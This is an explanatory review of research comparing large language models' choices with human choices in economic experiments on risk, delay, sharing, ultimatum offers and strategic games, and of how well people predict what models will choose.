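# Do large language models choose as people do about risk, time, sharing and strategy, and do people judge the match correctly?

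## What is compared when a model's choices are set against people's?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. People at first used them mostly to write and look things up, but now also let them make decisions, or act on their recommendations, in areas such as financial trading, hiring and pricing. Economists have responded by giving models the choice problems they have long given people in laboratories: how much to gamble, how long to wait for money, how much to share with a stranger, and whether to cooperate. In a smaller body of work, researchers ask people what they expect a model to choose.

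The best choice in these problems depends on the preferences of whoever has to live with it, whereas a factual question, such as the boiling point of ethanol, has the same answer for everyone. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) describe such decisions as trade-offs: a larger payment against an earlier one, efficiency against equality, a risky reward with a higher average against a safer one with a lower average. Two people can agree on every fact, do the same arithmetic and still put different amounts of their savings into shares because one of them minds losses more, and neither has made a mistake. A model can therefore know everything relevant about the problem and still choose badly for a given user.

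In He and colleagues' notation, ω is the decision problem and θ is the chooser's type, such as their generosity or taste for risk. The choice that suits that person best is a(ω, θ). A model with no information about the user picks y(ω), which depends only on the problem. The model's bias, b(ω), is y(ω) minus the average of a(ω, θ) over the population.

Actual alignment is how close a model's choices come to human choices in the same problem. A model is well aligned with the average person when its bias, b(ω), is near zero. Its alignment with a particular user depends on the distance between its choice, y(ω), and that user's choice, a(ω, θ). This distance can be large even when the bias is zero.

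Perceived alignment is how close people believe a model's choices are to human choices, or to their own. Researchers measure it by asking people to predict what the model will choose. Suppose a user would give a stranger 20 tokens out of 100, and the model would give 50. A user who predicts 50 knows the model is a poor match and can keep the decision. A user who predicts 25 may well let the model decide, and it would then give away 30 tokens more than the user wanted. The people He and colleagues studied tended to be more like the second user. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the choice of the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

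### Choosing, predicting and imitating

A user can present the same sharing problem to a model as a request for a choice ("Decide for me"), a prediction ("How much do people usually give?") or an imitation ("You are a retired teacher from Ohio; how much do you give?"). The answers can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a model might correctly predict that people give about a quarter of the money and still give half when it acts for someone.

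Each task also has its own standard of success. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) test prediction in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* One of their sample prompts describes a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee, including his occupation, schooling, health and religion, and asks whether he owns his home or rents. The survey recorded each real respondent's answer, so Gao and colleagues can score the model by its error, even though the prompt reads like role play. They then ask how many real observations a conventional statistical method needs to predict as well as the model. The answer was about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership.

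In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) study how models imitate people. They had GPT-4 take the role of a socialist, a libertarian or someone in between and judge whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, collecting 100 answers for each combination of politics and price. They aim to learn about humans, which they explicitly distinguish from studying the models' own behaviour. In their dictator games, where one player decides alone how much of a sum another receives, a model told to care only about equity picked the equal outcome, and a model told to be selfish picked the selfish one. Following such instructions is useful for simulation, but these results leave open what the model does for a user who has given none.

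He and colleagues study that last case. They tell the model that it is a "powerful decision-making agent" serving a busy user and that the user may receive money depending on its answer, and then they present the problem. They give the model no persona and do not ask it to guess what people do.

### The ten problems

Eight of the ten problems come from Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv's *Testing the Waters* (2021), which compared how different pools of participants behave. The other two, a beauty contest and one more dictator game, were added by He and colleagues. Payoffs are in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each.

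| Problem | What the chooser decides | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| First risk problem | How many of 100 tokens to wager | 35% chance: 3 tokens back per token wagered. 65% chance: nothing back |
| Second risk problem | How many of 200 tokens to wager | 50% chance: 2.5 tokens back per token wagered. 50% chance: nothing back |
| Delay | The smallest sum in 60 days, from 150 to 400 tokens, that is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | A computer draws a sum between 150 and 400. If it exceeds the stated sum, the chooser gets it in 60 days; if it falls short, the chooser gets 150 in 30 days |
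| Dictator games with 100, 200 and 300 tokens | How many tokens to give a stranger | The stranger gets 1 token per token given |
| Doubled dictator game | How many of 100 tokens to give | The stranger gets 2 tokens per token given |
| Halved dictator game | How many of 100 tokens to give | The stranger gets half a token per token given |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A (cooperate) or B (defect) | Both cooperate: 80 each. Both defect: 70 each. One of each: 60 for the cooperator, 90 for the defector |
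| Beauty contest | A whole number from 0 to 100 | The entry closest to two-thirds of the average wins 5,000 tokens |

The human participants made choices in nine of these. They saw the 200-token dictator game only later, when they had to predict the model's answer.

In the first risk problem, each wagered token returns 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 tokens on average, so wagering everything returns 105 tokens on average instead of a certain 100, with a 65% chance of ending up with nothing. In the second, each wagered token returns 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 on average, so wagering everything returns 250 on average instead of a certain 200, with a 50% chance of nothing. Someone who cares only about the average payoff therefore wagers everything in both problems.

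Risk aversion, a preference for a safer option over a riskier one with a higher average payoff, is a reason to hold some tokens back. How many depends on the person and on what they count as being at stake. One standard textbook form of risk aversion values money by its logarithm. For someone who values money this way and counts only the tokens in front of them, the best wager is 2.5 tokens out of 100 in the first problem and about 33 out of 200 in the second. If they instead count their total wealth, and it is even four dollars, the same formula makes it best to wager everything in both problems, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over a change of ten or twenty cents.

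The delay problem measures discounting, the tendency to value a payment less the later it arrives. Its payment rule makes an honest answer the best one. Suppose someone values 200 tokens in 60 days as much as 150 in 30. If they claim to need 250, a draw of 230 leaves them with the 150, though they would have preferred the 230. If they claim to need only 170, a draw of 180 gives them 180 tokens in 60 days, which they like less than 150 in 30. There is no single rational answer. A person who does not discount states 150, and interest of 5% a year would add less than one token over the month. A person who states 200 treats a month's delay as losing a quarter of the payment's value.

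A purely selfish player gives nothing in any dictator game. A player who wants equal payoffs gives half in the plain versions, about 33 tokens in the doubled game (leaving 67 each) and about 67 in the halved game (leaving 33 each). A player who wants the largest combined payoff gives everything in the doubled game and nothing in the halved one. The multipliers therefore help to separate motives that can lead to the same choice in a single split of 100 tokens.

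Defection is the dominant choice in the prisoner's dilemma because it pays more whatever the other player does. A defector earns 90 tokens instead of 80 if the other player cooperates, and 70 instead of 60 if the other player defects. Yet both players earn more if they both cooperate (80 each) than if they both defect (70 each). Switching from defection to cooperation always loses a player 10 tokens and gains the other player 20. Giving in the doubled dictator game has the same two-for-one rate, so in both games someone who values a stranger's earnings at more than half their own has a good reason to be generous.

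Game theory solves the beauty contest by repeated reasoning. The average cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed 67, and players who see this have no reason to choose a higher number. If nobody goes above 67, the target cannot exceed 45. Another round of reasoning lowers the ceiling to 30, the next to 20, and further rounds bring it towards zero. Everyone choosing 1 is also stable because entries must be whole numbers, and the target would then be two-thirds, which is nearer to 1 than to 0. Preferences hardly matter in this game, since everybody wants the prize, but players differ in how many rounds of reasoning they expect from the others.

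These benchmarks don't describe how people choose. Participants in the study by He and colleagues wagered 32 of 100 tokens and 92 of 200 on average, 57% of them cooperated, and their average guess in the beauty contest was 51. That average makes the target 34, so a player who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost. A model that always matched the benchmarks would count as badly aligned with human choices, even where it earned its user more.

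### Reading a choice off a model

A language model produces text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. Computer scientists call these pieces tokens, but this report calls them "text tokens" to distinguish them from the tokens used as money in the experiments. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every text token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

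He and colleagues told the model to reply with only a number, so the first text token of its reply is its choice. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface gives the probabilities of the 20 most likely text tokens, which on average covered 99.6% of the total probability. Suppose that in a dictator game the model puts 60% on "50", 30% on "40" and 10% on "0". Its average choice is then 42, although it never gives that number. In the prisoner's dilemma, He and colleagues recorded the probability of "A". The reported probabilities vary slightly from one query to the next, so the team asked each question 100 times and averaged the results, as planned in their preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

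The average also depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Changing only the temperature moves the average for the invented model above from 42 at T = 1 to 47 at T = 0.5 or 37 at T = 2. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely answer, 50.

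When a company does not reveal the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, researchers have to estimate them by asking the same question many times in fresh conversations and counting the answers. With two Gemini 1.5 models, He and colleagues posed each problem 1,000 times. Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) puts the margin of error for a choice made half the time at about nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480.

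The first token of a text answer can also mislead. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token probabilities of instruction-following models often disagreed with the answers the models then wrote. Asking for only a number reduces this problem, but it also meant that GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without any visible working. Many newer models reason at length before answering, and their answer depends on how that reasoning happened to go. For these models, repeated sampling is often the only method available. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, could neither set the temperature nor obtain token scores for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In risky choices, according to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), reasoning models tend towards the highest expected payoff, while conversational models respond more to how the problem is presented.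 Results for a model therefore apply to the prompt, temperature and mode of answering that were used.

People and models also face slightly different situations. He and colleagues gave both nearly identical wording, except that people saw the prisoner's dilemma as a table and the model read it as prose. But only the people played for real money. Real stakes can change people's choices. Foster points to lottery experiments in which participants became more risk-averse when real prizes were larger, but not when hypothetical prizes were.

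### Averages, distributions and individuals

Suppose ten people each divide 100 tokens with a stranger, and all of them give 30. In a second group of ten, four people give nothing and six give 50. Both groups give 30 on average. A model that always gives 30 matches both averages, but nobody in the second group gives that amount. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is zero in the first group and 24.5 in the second. Real people look more like the second group. In a study by He and colleagues, participants gave 27 of 100 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

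A matching average is weak evidence that a model chooses as people do. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing models with people in an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. Several models came reasonably close to the human averages for the number of packs bought. But none came as close to the full human distribution as a crude baseline that ignored the promotion and reused the pooled human answers every time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far off as the baseline. The models did better on which brand people chose, where the strongest beat every baseline of this kind.

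Pooling can also make a model seem to mix its choices evenly when it is following a fixed rule. In one version of Foster's experiment, the payoffs gave the model no reason to prefer either of two actions, and theory predicts an even mix. Google's Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, each action's pooled share was exactly one half.

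Some measures of human likeness even give higher scores to answers that vary less than people's do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which a random model answer was, on average across games, more probable under the human distribution than a random human answer. The second invented group shows how this can happen. A human answer drawn from it has an average probability of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 within the group. A model that always gives 50 scores higher, at 0.6, even though it never gives the answers that four in ten people gave.

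A model can match the whole distribution of choices and still match individuals poorly. In the second group, 40% of people give nothing and the rest give 50. A model that always gives 30 misses each user's own choice by 20 or 30 tokens, and its average squared error is 600, the variance of the group. A model that gives nothing 40% of the time and 50 the rest of the time reproduces the group exactly, but it draws its answer regardless of who is asking, and its average squared error is 1,200. This second model is good for simulating a population but, on this measure, worse than the first for someone delegating a decision. To do well for individuals, a model needs information about them and has to use it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared predictions about individuals with those people's real answers and found that the predictions varied less. On one large collection of outcomes, their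 typical spread was about half the human spread, and for 28 outcomes the model gave everyone the same answer.

Models can make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, and varied the context in ways known to sway people, for example by presenting the purchase as a treat. Every model moved towards the premium product, as people do. Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that people move because a treat makes them attend more to quality and less to price. Among the ten models whose scores they could inspect, only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. A model that matches people's choices at one set of prices may therefore not match them at another.

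## How do models' choices about risk and delay compare with people's?

Economists first tested whether a model's choices were consistent with one another. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo divide budgets in problems about risk, delay, sharing and consumption. Budget choices can be tested for consistency without deciding which choice is best. For example, someone is inconsistent if they buy basket X when they could have afforded basket Y, and later buy Y when X would have cost less, because the two purchases suggest opposite preferences. According to the summary in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on consistency, and its choices varied less than theirs. But consistency is weak evidence that a model chooses as people do, since a person who always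 keeps the whole budget is as consistent as one who always wagers it all.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, turned to how strong a model's preferences are. They took formulas that economists use to describe people's choices and fitted them to models' choices. One of their tests used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The formula has an envy coefficient, for disliking having less than the other player, and a guilt coefficient, for disliking having more. The models generally showed more guilt and less envy than people, except that Llama 2 13B rejected every offer. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in Google's Gemma, which accepted almost any positive offer. Ross, Kim and Lo also found that models' loss aversion,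 a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains, depended on the context, as Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) note in *What Do LLMs Want?*

In an early study of delay, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), Goli and Singh examined how GPT chooses between sooner and later payments and whether its choices depend on the language of the prompt.

### Reading risk aversion from a model's scores

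The most detailed estimates of risk aversion come from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who tested twelve models in June 2026. Before the software draws the next text token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The odds between two answers depend only on the gap between their scores. At a temperature of 1:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(score of A − score of B)

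With a gap of zero, the two answers are equally likely. A gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely.

The economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula for people in 1972. In his model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. Economists can't observe a person's utilities directly, so they estimate them from many choices. Seven of the twelve language models have published weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read their scores directly. They asked the other five each question repeatedly and inferred the scores from the share of A and B answers.

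However, the answer "A" may score highly because of the option it stands for or because it comes first, so its score may not measure the option's utility. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

Each question offered two annual portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, and asked for a one-letter answer. Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, is worth

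μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A chooser with a β of zero cares only about the return, and a higher β means more risk aversion. For example, one portfolio might return 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier portfolio adds 4 points of return but raises the bracketed term, the squared return plus the squared standard deviation, from 289 to 1,044. It is therefore worth taking only if β is below 4/755, or about 0.0053. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, would take the safer portfolio, while GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, would take the riskier one.

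All twelve models were risk averse (β above zero), but the estimates of β differed almost fourfold. If the standard deviation of a portfolio's return rose from 30% to 35%, the return would have to rise from 10% to about 11.1% for Qwen 3 (8B) and about 15.2% for Ministral 3 to make up for the extra risk.

The next table gives the estimates and scores from 0 to 1 on three of the six tests Buchanan and Foster used to check whether the models' answers behave like preferences.

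| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Ranks portfolios without cycles | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
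| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The models did well on four of the six tests. Most put nearly all their probability on the permitted letters, although Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of it elsewhere. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When Buchanan and Foster improved a portfolio step by step from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the models switched at some point from preferring the reference to preferring the other portfolio. A model that ranked X above Y and Y above Z nearly always ranked X above Z.

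The models did badly on the other two tests. If A and B are the same portfolio, each letter should get half the probability, but most models put almost all of it on one letter. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds between those two, but it did in every model.

Buchanan and Foster consider position bias between identical portfolios harmless, since the user ends up with the same investment either way, but their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. Across the seven open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% of those in which the two portfolios scored equally on the formula. The user's own taste for risk should decide such close trade-offs.

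The wording of the question also changes the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the sentences in their question with a compact list of the same numbers, the β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which moved it from the second most risk-averse model in the table to nearly indifferent to risk. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. They also let four models reason before answering, which lowered β in two and raised it in the other two. The ranking in the table therefore applies only to the original wording and to immediate answers.

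A developer can also set a model's risk aversion deliberately. Buchanan and Foster did this by fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each training question, they calculated the gap between the scores a chooser with the target β would give A and B, then adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer to that. They also trained it to treat identical portfolios alike and to ignore worse third options.

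On questions the model had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both differ from their targets by more than the margin of error, but the differences are too small to matter to an investor. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost exactly alike. Adding a worse third option affected the nearly risk-neutral version's choices less than the original model's, but it affected the more risk-averse version's choices more than the original's.

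### Are models as risk averse as people?

The portfolio estimates don't show how models compare with people, because no people took the task. A model can be risk averse and still choose very differently from people. In the first gamble used by He and colleagues, participants wagered 32 of 100 tokens on average. A model that wagered 5 and a model that wagered 90 would both count as risk averse, because each held back tokens from a bet that pays off on average. Yet the first would have wagered 27 tokens fewer than the average participant, and the second 58 more. To measure such differences, people and models have to face the same bets, as people and GPT-4o did in that experiment.

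Bini and colleagues use a coarser method to compare models with people. They asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen classic questions, 100 times each, and took the answer most people give from earlier studies. They counted an answer as rational if it agreed with standard theory, and as human-like if it departed from the theory in the way most people do.

In one question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In a second question, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same all 100 times. Llama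 3 70B avoided the gamble in both questions, also all 100 times.

Six of the sixteen questions concern preferences, five of them about risk and one about delay. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. The other ten concern beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and have correct answers. Gemini gave mostly correct answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude to eight each, and Llama to five.

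Newer models were about 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences, and about 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Larger models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones of the same generation to give a rational answer about beliefs. They were also 21 points more likely to give a human-like answer about preferences, but with only six questions, that last difference could be due to chance. Another weakness of the size comparison is that Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, though they have no parameter count for GPT-4o and only an unofficial one for GPT-4.

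"Human-like" here means choosing the majority's answer, so a model can score perfectly without ever giving the minority's answer. The questions may also be in the models' training data, since psychologists have published and discussed them for decades.

Bini and colleagues also repeated a 2022 investment experiment by Bose and colleagues, in which people looked at share-price charts and decided how much of 1,000 units to invest. People tend to invest more in shares whose gains stand out on the chart. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each came closer to this pattern than the smaller model from the same company, but GPT-4 and Gemini did not reproduce it, since their estimated effects were still slightly below zero.

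### Estimating inequality aversion

Cook and colleagues, at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, used a method much like Buchanan and Foster's to study sharing, and they had human estimates for comparison. They gave ten open models, among them versions of Mistral, Phi 4 and Llama 4, a dictator game. If the model offers a share p of the pot and keeps the rest, and p is no more than half, the formula values the result at

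(1 − p) − g(1 − 2p)

The coefficient g measures guilt, the dislike of ending up ahead. Each extra percentage point the giver offers lowers their own share by one point and narrows the gap between the players by two. The giver therefore does best by offering an even split if g is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. Eight of the models had a coefficient, g, between about 1.5 and 3.7, while the average for people is between 0.4 and 0.5, according to a review of earlier experiments that they cite (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022). Llama 4 Maverick had a g of about 0.2, and they could not estimate a value for Gemma 3 because it so often gave nothing.

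The difference in the coefficients exaggerates the difference in behaviour. An even split is the best offer whether g is 1.5 or 3.7, and the estimate of g rises when a model strays from that split less often. The human average combines people who share equally with people who keep everything. Part of the gap may therefore reflect that one model's choices vary less than the choices of many different people.

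In Cook and colleagues' study, offers also depended on the model's role. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% of the pot when it was the player, but recommended offering about 1% when it advised the player. Users could therefore get very different offers depending on whether they ask the model for advice or let it decide. Disguising the game as a currency trade also moved offers towards zero.

It is doubtful that such coefficients describe a model's behaviour more generally. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 preference profiles to adopt, then used 15 standard tests to measure how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. These measurements did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games where private gain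 conflicts with the common good. Estimates from one of the games were somewhat useful for predicting choices in the others.

### How patient are models?

There is much less evidence on delay than on risk. Bini and colleagues included only one question about delay, which tests for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people are most impatient when a payment is close. For example, someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer every time and Llama 3 70B gave it 93% of the time, but GPT-4 never did. The question tests whether models, like people, are more impatient when a payment is close, but it doesn't measure how patient they are overall.

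In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between models' patience and people's. They used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Its usual scoring assumes that a payment of A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means less patience. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were between an eighth and a third of that. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and between $88 and $95 to the models.

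The delay problem of He and colleagues asks what sum in 60 days is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. With the same rates, the formula predicts an answer of about 192 tokens for a typical person and between 157 and 167 for the models. Someone who left such decisions to one of these models would wait for gains they themselves considered too small.

These models may not have a stable level of patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the models' preferences shifted with the context. Reasoning step by step made a model with four billion parameters favour the present more, but made a model with eight billion parameters more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. An orderly chooser waits more often when the extra payment is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering,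 did not follow this pattern. A discount rate calculated from such choices predicts little about the next choice.

Cook and colleagues instead inferred patience from a simulated job search. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a wage offer each day. Once the worker accepts an offer, they earn that wage every day from then on. A worker who waits gives up income now for the chance of a better wage later, so a patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

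Suppose the benefit is 20 a day and each offer is either 50 or 100, with equal probability. Let d be the value today of one unit of income tomorrow. Accepting 50 is worth 50/(1 − d). Refusing it and taking whatever comes tomorrow is worth 20 + 75d/(1 − d), because tomorrow's offer averages 75. The two are equal when d is 30/55, or about 0.55, so a worker who accepts the 50 has a d below 0.55 and one who refuses it has a higher d. Cook and colleagues varied the wage to find where each model switched from refusing to accepting. They also allowed for a stated daily chance that the worker dies, which makes waiting less attractive even to a patient person.

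The models' answers were often inconsistent with any level of patience. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which meant earning less that day and every day after. Larger models did this less often, but the versions of Phi 4 trained to reason did worse than the ordinary version. Many models also recognised the textbook problem behind the story, so Cook and colleagues wrote two more versions, about selling goods and financial assets.

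The results are harder to interpret because the instructions told the model to maximise its lifetime income. A worker who took this literally would discount the future only for the chance of dying, so a lower d might reflect a failure to work out the best strategy rather than impatience.

Tests on newer models mostly don't measure patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years in the key questions. Only the smaller payment arrives in time, so these questions test whether a model takes the deadline into account. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B chose the late payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options.

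*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with people on choices between whole lives. The model and a broadly representative sample of Americans saw pairs of life stories that differed in matters such as income, longevity and working conditions, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the model valued several features of a life about as much as people did.

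A model that always picks the majority's choice can predict people's choices better than another person's choice does. The similar values are stronger evidence that GPT-5.4 resembles the average American in how it weighs income against other things, but they don't measure how much it would gamble or how long it would wait.

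## How do models' choices about sharing and in games compare with people's?

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with 88,595 people who had played the same games on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. Most of these people were college or high-school students. The games included a dictator game, an ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma over five rounds, and three others:

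- In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return.
- In the public goods game, four players each decide how much to put into a common pot, and each receives half of the total. A dollar in the pot costs the contributor 50 cents and earns each of the other three 50 cents.
- In the bomb game, a player opens some of 100 boxes and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them holds the bomb.

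Each model played each role 30 times in separate sessions. Mei and colleagues could not pay the models, so they asked how the models would play.

This version of the Turing test compares choices instead of asking a judge to tell a machine from a person in conversation. A computer draws one choice from the model and one from a random person, then checks which is more common among people. The model wins if its choice is more common and ties if both are equally common. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a random person did in the same test, while GPT-3.5 did so less often. GPT-4 did worse than people in only two of the eight roles, as the investor in the trust game and in the prisoner's dilemma.

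However, this measure too favours answers that vary less than people's. A model that always makes the most common human choice can never lose, while a random person often does. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who also knew how the model plays would reach a different verdict.

GPT-4 gave away exactly half in every dictator game and offered exactly half in every ultimatum game. Many people kept everything as dictators, returned nothing as bankers or put nothing into the common pot, but neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 ever did. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 77%, compared with 45% of people. Mei and colleagues also matched GPT-4's choices with those of random people. In all seven roles that have a partner, GPT-4's partners earned more than they would have with another person. GPT-4 itself earned less than people did, except in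 the ultimatum game.

To find a goal that could account for these choices, Mei and colleagues assumed that a player values an outcome at

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A selfish player has a b of 1, and a player who cares only about the total has a b of 0.5. The b that best fit the choices across all games was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people.

Weighting both players' payoffs equally explains why GPT-4 cooperates, since cooperation raises the total, but not why it splits money evenly in the dictator game, where the total is fixed. Mei and colleagues therefore also tried a version of the formula that uses square roots of the payoffs, so that each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. In that version, a player who weights both sides equally does best by splitting evenly.

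The best weight also varied by game, and in the ultimatum game it was purely selfish. One reason is that people often reject low offers, so even a selfish player can do well by offering half. Another is that GPT-4, as the responder, was most often willing to accept just $1, while fewer than a fifth of people would do the same.

### Offers that the other player can refuse

A generous proposer and a selfish but cautious one may make the same offer in an ultimatum game. People offer a little over 40% of the sum on average. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models what they would offer and the smallest share they would accept, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI.

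| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | 36% |

Llama 3.3's average offer looked the most like people's, but its individual offers were very different from theirs. With $10 at stake, it offered roughly 90% of the money when playing for itself and recommended offering about 20% when advising a person. Cook and colleagues found a similar gap between playing and advising in Llama 4 Scout.

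As the sum to be shared grew, DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models offered a smaller share, and Gemma offered a larger one. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed.

The models often gave the risk of rejection as their reason for offering more than half, though such offers look purely generous. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give away $9 so that the other player would be likely to accept. This is poor advice for someone who wants money, since most responders who would accept $9 would also accept $5. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not show how a model arrived at its offer. The offers may come from a kind of generosity that the explanations don't mention.

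Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models' offers would cost the proposer. They assumed that a human responder accepts only offers of at least 25%. If the sum is $100, the best offer is then $25, which leaves the proposer with $75. An offer of $50 leaves the proposer with a third less, and an offer of $5 leaves the proposer with nothing because the responder refuses it.

By this measure, every model gave up a substantial part of what it could have earned. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be polite and helpful may explain this. But some of the largest losses came from offers that were too low. When Gemma advised a person playing against another person, the assumed responder would have rejected all of its offers. In the same situation, GPT-5 mini's offers would have lost about 92% of the attainable payoff.

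Giving models both a dictator game and an ultimatum game helps separate generosity from caution. A selfish proposer has a reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, and a proposer who always wants equality offers half in both. Neither has a reason to offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

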